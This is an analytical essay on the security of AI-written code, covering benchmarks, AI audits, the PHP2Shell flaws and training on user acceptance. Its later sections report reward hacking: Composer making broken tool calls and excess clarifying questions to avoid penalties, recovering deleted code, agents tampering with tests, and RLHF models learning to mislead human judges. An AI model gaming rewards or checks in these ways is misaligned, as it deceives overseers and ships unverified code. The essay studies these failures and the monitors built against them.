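The share of secure programs rose considerably, but the number that were both correct and secure barely changed because more programs failed the functional tests. Six programs failed these tests only with the security requirements. In four of them, the code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1". Another refused to start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. The other two programs had real coding errors.

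A team that relied on these tests would discard the application with the better password rule and might keep one with a weaker rule. However, Farinha generated only one program per task and prompt, which is too few to establish how much the requirements improved security.

Agents have more trouble with security when they change existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark built from real features in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. For each feature, the researchers restored the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but did not mention the security risk. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code, and the agents could run their code and revise it.

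SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57% of the tasks, the most of any agent, but 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share of all solutions that were both correct and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, a much smaller gain than on BaxBench.

One of the vulnerable solutions was also for a login system, but its flaw was harder to see than SQL injection. Django, a framework for building websites in Python, deliberately takes about as long to reject an unknown username as a wrong password. The agent's code returned immediately if an account existed but had no usable password. An attacker could time the responses to find out which of these accounts exist, then send their owners fraudulent emails. The function always returned the correct result, so an ordinary functional test would pass.

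The benchmark includes only features that human programmers wrote insecurely the first time, so the 79% is not an estimate for everyday AI code. The results show that working code can easily be insecure on difficult tasks, but not that agents are more likely than people to write insecure code.

### The latest scores

Endor Labs, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, runs newer agents on the SusVibes tasks. It leaves out tasks whose security tests require details an agent could hardly guess, and it doesn't count solutions the agent remembered or looked up. The last column shows what share of the solutions that passed the functional tests were also secure.

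| Agent and model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of functional solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The last row comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November 2026. Fable 5.2's lower functional score probably doesn't mean it writes worse code, because Endor removed 63 solutions that the model had recalled from training. The remaining solutions cover a different mix of tasks, so Fable 5.2's 57% isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.1's 43%. A recalled fix is still useful to a developer, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would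 handle unfamiliar code.

These results bear on Krycho's idea that tools that make fewer obvious mistakes also make fewer subtle ones. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both produced working code more often than their predecessors, and a larger share of that code was secure. Memorized answers don't explain Astra's gain, since *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor found no confirmed cases of cheating. However, Opus 5 produced working code much less often than Fable 5.1, yet about the same share of it was secure.

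A clearer exception comes from the original study, where Claude 4 Sonnet passed far more functional tests overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the tasks for which all four models produced working code, 18.3% of Claude's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini's. A large improvement in visible quality may therefore be a sign of better security, but smaller differences between models are a poor guide to which is safer.

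In Endor's results, 89 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were still vulnerable, so passing the functional tests was far from sufficient for security. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, goes too far in concluding from these results that passing tests "tells you nothing about security". Endor counts a solution as secure only if it also works, so its scores can't show whether solutions that pass the functional tests are safer than solutions that fail them.

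Haynes also estimates the cost of finding the secure solutions. Reviewing all 156 would cost $7,800 if each took an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour, while running the agent cost $672. The half hour is an assumption, and even a careful review might miss a flaw like the one in Django. But the difference in cost explains why teams are tempted to merge whatever passes the tests.

### Agents that check code

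Haynes's estimate assumes that people do the reviewing. Agents can now write tests, run scanners and audit code for vulnerabilities, without the boredom that sets in when people review many patches. If a developer can request an attack test as easily as a new feature, it matters much less whether that developer would have thought of trying the input `alice' --`. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* suggested in 2023 that automatically generated tests could warn programmers about flaws in suggestions they had accepted.

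*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives one good example of an agent doing this, in a task from Home Assistant, software that controls devices in people's homes. The original code let anyone on the network read its error log, which could contain private information. Fable 5.1 read the code that checks logins, noticed that certain files bypassed the check, and put the log behind it. It then wrote a temporary test for unusual cases. The task took 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66.

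The agent found that problem by reading the code and ran it mainly to check its solution. A task involving Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs, needed much more reading and running. When a program assigned a list to itself in a new form, the original compiler stored the list's new length before copying its contents. Later safety checks then used the wrong length, so a program could read or write memory outside the list. According to Haynes, the compiler still passes every functional test in the project when the two steps are put back in the unsafe order. Fable 5.1 found the safe order after 23.7 minutes and 64 commands, including tests with large numbers of generated inputs.

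Endor picked these tasks because no other agent on its leaderboard had solved them securely, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The same agent left vulnerabilities in more than half of its working solutions, even though it could run code and Endor had told it to follow good security practice.

Separate audits look more promising. Trail of Bits, a security company, uses AI to look for bugs in open-source projects. By August 2026, it had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them and had yet to decide on fixes for another 213. One report concerned go-jose, a library for the signed tokens that websites often use to recognize logged-in users. The library accepted a forged signature if the accompanying key was malformed in a certain way, and honest users would have no reason to try such a key.

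The remaining 1,357 reports, about two thirds of the total, had no fix listed. Trail of Bits labels them as confirmed, but its total also includes reports closed during the first round of checking, so some may have been false alarms. Maintainers do some of the work of checking reports and reviewing fixes, so cheap audits can add a new queue of work for human reviewers.

AI audits also miss many vulnerabilities. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* tests how well models find vulnerabilities in application code, using a score that combines the share of real vulnerabilities found with the share of reports that are correct. In July 2026, the leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 35.58, taking 3 hours and 39 minutes and costing about $56. Later models have probably improved on this result.

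Different models also seem to find different bugs. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports this for three models. If the bugs are real, a small overlap suggests that many more remain. Suppose two models each find 10 real bugs and only 2 appear on both lists. The second model then found 20% of the first model's bugs. If it also found about 20% of all the bugs, there are about 50 in total, and the two models together missed about 32. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, so it will be wrong if the models specialize in different kinds of bugs or tend to find the same easy ones.

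Running several models is likely to find more problems than running one model repeatedly, though it produces more reports to check. Companies could also use audits to compare accepted and rejected suggestions, at least for vulnerabilities audits can find.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A serious vulnerability can go unnoticed for years in heavily used software. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let someone run commands on a vulnerable server without logging in. Security researchers had found the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

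*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the flaws in PHP had survived for years. Few programs are used more than PHP, so crashes or wrong results on ordinary websites would have led to complaints long before. But ordinary visitors have no reason to send the input that triggers these flaws, so even an enormous number of successful visits was little evidence that PHP was secure. A developer who has kept an AI suggestion for ten minutes, or even a year, has even less evidence that the suggestion is secure.

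PHP also has experienced maintainers and publicly available code, so the flaws the audits found had escaped human reviewers as well as users. That is impressive, but one famous discovery can't show how many other flaws the models missed or how many false alarms researchers had to sort through.

Attackers also used the discovery. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. TechTarget reports that word of the flaws leaked early, so both accounts can be true.

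Popular AI reports that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes. Many website operators took their services offline on October 21 as a precaution while they prepared to update. Some first had to find out whether they were running PHP.

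## What happens when models are trained on acceptance

Ordinary use doesn't expose flaws like PHP2Shell, so a company that trains a coding model on its users' reactions won't learn about them that way. A misleading acceptance rate can lead to bad decisions even if the vendor only reads it. Training on the rate also changes the model in whatever way raises it, whether or not the code gets better.

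### From a keystroke to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions with a reward and making high-scoring actions more likely. For whole programs, the reward can come from running tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) explains that this rarely works for completions, because many are fragments that can't run by themselves. Researchers have instead rewarded models for producing text similar to what a programmer wrote, which treats the programmer's code as the right answer. A vendor with many users can also reward a model for suggestions that users accept.

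Cursor does this with Tab, its completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. Rewards of +0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would move the threshold to 10%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

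According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub had already used the same kind of data in 2022, in a separate filter for Copilot. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. The filter only determined whether users saw the code, but Cursor's method also changes the code that the model writes.

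To train Tab, Cursor shows users suggestions with some random variation, records which ones they accept, and adjusts the model to make the rewarded choices more likely. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before adjusting it again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, users who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70, with fewer interruptions. Neither figure measures correctness, so the accepted code could have become better or worse.

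### What the reward pays for

H and F, the chances that a developer accepts a correct and an incorrect suggestion, show how much this reward depends on correctness. If *c* is the share of suggestions that are correct, the expected reward per suggestion in Cursor's example is:

*F* + *c*(*H* − *F*) − 0.25

Suppose users accept 74% of correct suggestions and 51% of incorrect ones, the rates from the assertion experiment. An incorrect suggestion then receives an average reward of 0.26, so the model gets more reward for showing it than for showing nothing. A correct suggestion receives 0.49, so training still favors correct code.

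But the model can also increase its reward by making incorrect code more convincing. Raising the share of correct suggestions from 60% to 70% increases the average reward by 0.023. If the share stays at 60% but errors become harder to spot, so that F rises from 51% to 57%, the reward increases by about the same amount. If H and F are equal, as they may nearly be for security, *c* drops out of the formula and correctness has no effect on the reward.

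In real use, people accept far fewer completions than these rates imply, so the figures only illustrate the incentive. Training produces whichever change is easier for the model to learn.

The simple version of the reward also depends only on the user's first decision. If a user accepts a suggestion, runs it, sees an error and deletes it, the model still receives +0.75. The argument from use relies on developers discarding code that fails, so it supports training on whether they keep a suggestion much better than training on whether they first accept it.

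### Raising the rate without better code

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, a paper by GitHub researchers, describes how a tool could easily raise its acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and showing the two parts one after the other. Suppose users accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If they would accept both halves of those 30, and reject the first half of each of the other 70 without seeing the second, they accept 60 of 130. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, although users get the same code and press Tab twice as often.

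The researchers still considered the acceptance rate useful for comparing small changes to a model, but less useful when the way the tool operates also changes. Training on acceptance can change how the tool operates by altering how long suggestions are and how often they appear. The researchers also warned that a single overall rate favors the most popular programming languages and uses, so a change that raises it could make the tool worse for everyone else.

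Mozannar and colleagues tested whether choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance favors fragments. If each line of a seven-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being what the user wants, the first line alone has a 90% chance of being right, but all seven together have only a 48% chance. A system that picks the suggestion most likely to be accepted should therefore choose the first line alone.

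Researchers trained a model on Microsoft programmers' Copilot records to predict whether a suggestion would be accepted. They then took the correct solutions to the 164 problems in HumanEval and cut each one off after every token (a word, symbol or piece of a word), which gave candidates ranging from the first token alone to the complete solution. The model ranked these candidates by predicted acceptance, and ideally it would rank the complete solution first.

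When the input was only the problem description, the model's top suggestions were spread almost evenly between very short fragments and complete solutions. When the input also included one or more lines of the solution, the top suggestion for over 60 of the 164 problems ended within the first fifth of the remaining code. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token.

All the candidates came from correct solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that predicted acceptance favors wrong code. It also used a fairly simple predictor, trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed to users. If Copilot mostly showed short suggestions, the predictor had little data on how users respond to long ones. Still, the experiment shows that choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance can lead to worse ones even when every option is correct.

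Vendors can reduce the incentive to split suggestions by rewarding length. Cursor's reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, presumably for this reason, and GitHub counts accepted characters. But rewarding length doesn't make the reward depend any more on whether the code works.

Hiding suggestions can also remove useful ones, as evidently happened in an A/B test reported in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*. The filter improved the acceptance rate but reduced the share of users' code that the tool completed.

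### Training an agent on live use

AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Cursor described how it applies a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version after its usual evaluations.

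In the A/B test described earlier, slightly more edits persisted and users sent slightly fewer dissatisfied replies, but the new version also responded 10.3% faster. Some users may have complained less because they waited less, so better code may not explain all of the small improvement in satisfaction.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. One used tool calls, which agents make to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

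Making a broken call let the model avoid a negative expected reward on tasks it was likely to fail. In a hypothetical example where success earns +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4. A broken call removed the task from the training data, which was equivalent to a reward of 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits, so Composer could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many questions. Without a correction, the agent would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

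Jackson and colleagues argue that because real users are hard to fool, each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

That is a fair description of these two cases. A company can easily count broken tool calls and missing edits, and a user who asked for a change and got another question would soon notice. Even so, Cursor says it caught the second exploit through monitoring and doesn't mention user complaints.

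A hidden vulnerability might not produce any such report. Suppose training made an agent more likely to leave out the check that stops users from editing other people's profiles. The code would be shorter, and the developer would see fewer errors while trying the page. The developer would be satisfied and keep the agent's code, so every figure in Cursor's A/B test could improve while the software became less secure.

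Composer also usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is far too soon to reveal most faults that depend on real traffic or an attacker. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback should help with faults users can see in the result.

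There is no evidence that this training has made Composer's code less secure, and Cursor reports no security results. A reward that ignores vulnerabilities does not directly encourage a model to add them, but it could do so indirectly if safer code is less convenient. For example, a developer might complain about the stricter password rule in Farinha's experiment, and training would then penalize the agent for that rule.

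### User feedback that improved test results

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides better evidence that user feedback can improve correctness. It used conversations between senior engineers at Alibaba and a coding assistant. A language model classified each of the engineers' replies by whether it expressed approval or rejection of the assistant's previous work. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers mostly just moved on to their next request.

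The team then trained a model to make the approved responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same conversations without the judgments. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%.

Unlike Cursor's A/B test, this comparison used a measure separate from the users' reactions. It supports the argument from use, at least for faults that tests detect. However, the feedback was much more informative than a Tab keystroke. Senior engineers explained in words what was wrong, and more than half of their objections concerned errors in carrying out the task. The team also compared the best version from each training method, which may exaggerate the differences somewhat.

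When the team removed all the rejected responses from ordinary training, the model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Keeping them at 80% of the normal weight instead raised the score to 44.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that developers often reject code for reasons other than errors, and that even a failed attempt can contain useful work.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

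*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how approval and correctness can diverge during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version of RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

The programming experiment used difficult algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments. Passing all the tests had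 a lower correlation with people's judgments, at 0.49.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run the code and write their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a confident correct judgment. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

After the model was trained, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs' correctness had barely changed. The share of wrong judgments rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. Training therefore raised F considerably, which is consistent with the reward formula.

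The students put slightly more effort into evaluating the programs the model wrote after training, taking longer and writing more tests. Incorrect programs from before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, but those from after training could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one case, the program from after training passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training. The incorrect programs from after training also had more complex logic and fewer separate functions, which made them harder to follow.

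The reward in this experiment didn't depend on any human decisions, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about training on acceptance. But the reward is quite similar to retention by a developer in a hurry, who tries a program on two easy inputs and keeps it if the results look right.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original code. They focused on the original paper's other task, answering questions about long stories. The training setup had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The model that gave the rewards didn't see the stories, so it could only reward answers that sounded plausible. When the researchers fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to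 72% instead of leaving it flat.

Chandna and colleagues examined the programming task less closely. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's answers were limited to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. For this task, they didn't repeat the training or the study with human judges.

Their criticism weakens the finding about readability and casts doubt on the size of the effect, but it doesn't fully explain why students approved more incorrect programs. Wen and colleagues also trained a version on all the tests, and that version became more correct and misled people far less often when it was wrong. It probably had the same length limits, and if so, the limits alone can't explain the difference between the two. The result comes from only ten judges and a small model that is now out of date.

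Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in real products that learned from their users. They are more skeptical that it happens when models are trained on ratings from people hired to judge answers. Acceptance is feedback from users, so this criticism offers little reassurance about training on it.

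### Rewards based on tests

Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests that thorough tests make a better reward than quick human approval. A test's result doesn't depend on how tidy the code looks, and a company can run millions of tests without waiting for users. But tests check only part of what a developer wants, and models can learn to exploit them too.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to create such rewards. An agent removes a feature from a working project, and the model in training has to write it again. The reward depends on whether the project's tests for that feature pass. As Composer improved, it found ways to recover deleted information instead of working it out. In one case, it found a file left by a tool that checks Python code, figured out the file's format and read the deleted function's signature, which gives its name and inputs. In another, it converted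 compiled Java code back into readable code to reconstruct part of an outside library.

These tricks don't necessarily produce bad code, and finding information in old files can be a useful skill. But the model earns a reward for finding a deleted version of the code, and no such version exists when a user asks for a new feature. Cursor found both exploits with AI tools that monitor the agent's actions.

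Models also sometimes recognize that they are in a simulation and try tricks to get a better reward, according to Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. This is a good reason for Cursor to train on live use as well, since the user's project is real.

The Qwen Team measured how common shortcuts can become. Its tasks came from real pull requests on GitHub, and the agent sometimes passed the tests after looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. After training on test results alone, an average of 28.57% of runs across three benchmarks passed while using a shortcut that the team's monitor recognized, and 40.22% passed without one. Late in training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of legitimate solutions fell sharply.

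The team then trained the model with a penalty for the shortcuts the monitor detected. Passes with a shortcut fell to 0.56%, and passes without one rose to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to apply the penalty and measure the results, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor missed. To reduce that risk, an AI reviewer regularly searched new runs for unfamiliar shortcuts, and the team added those that recurred to the monitor's list.

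Reading an agent's records reveals test exploits more easily than it reveals misplaced approval from users. An agent that looks up the original fix leaves a record of doing so, and an engineer who reads it can see that the agent broke the rules. If a developer accepts a plausible function with a hidden flaw, the record looks the same as it would for a sound function, so someone has to examine the code itself to tell the two apart.

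Judging code by its appearance causes problems even when the judges are AI models. The Qwen Team trained models to build web pages and had other models score them. When the judges were given only the source code and fixed screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. When the judging system clicked through the pages in a browser, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better on separate test tasks. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving their checks too.

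Training on users' reactions or ordinary tests does little to discourage vulnerable code. A vendor could include real attacks like those in BaxBench in the reward, so that insecure code would score badly even if it worked. But training might then favor code that stops only those attacks, like the login function that rejected names with two hyphens. To detect this, the vendor would have to keep some kinds of attack out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model.
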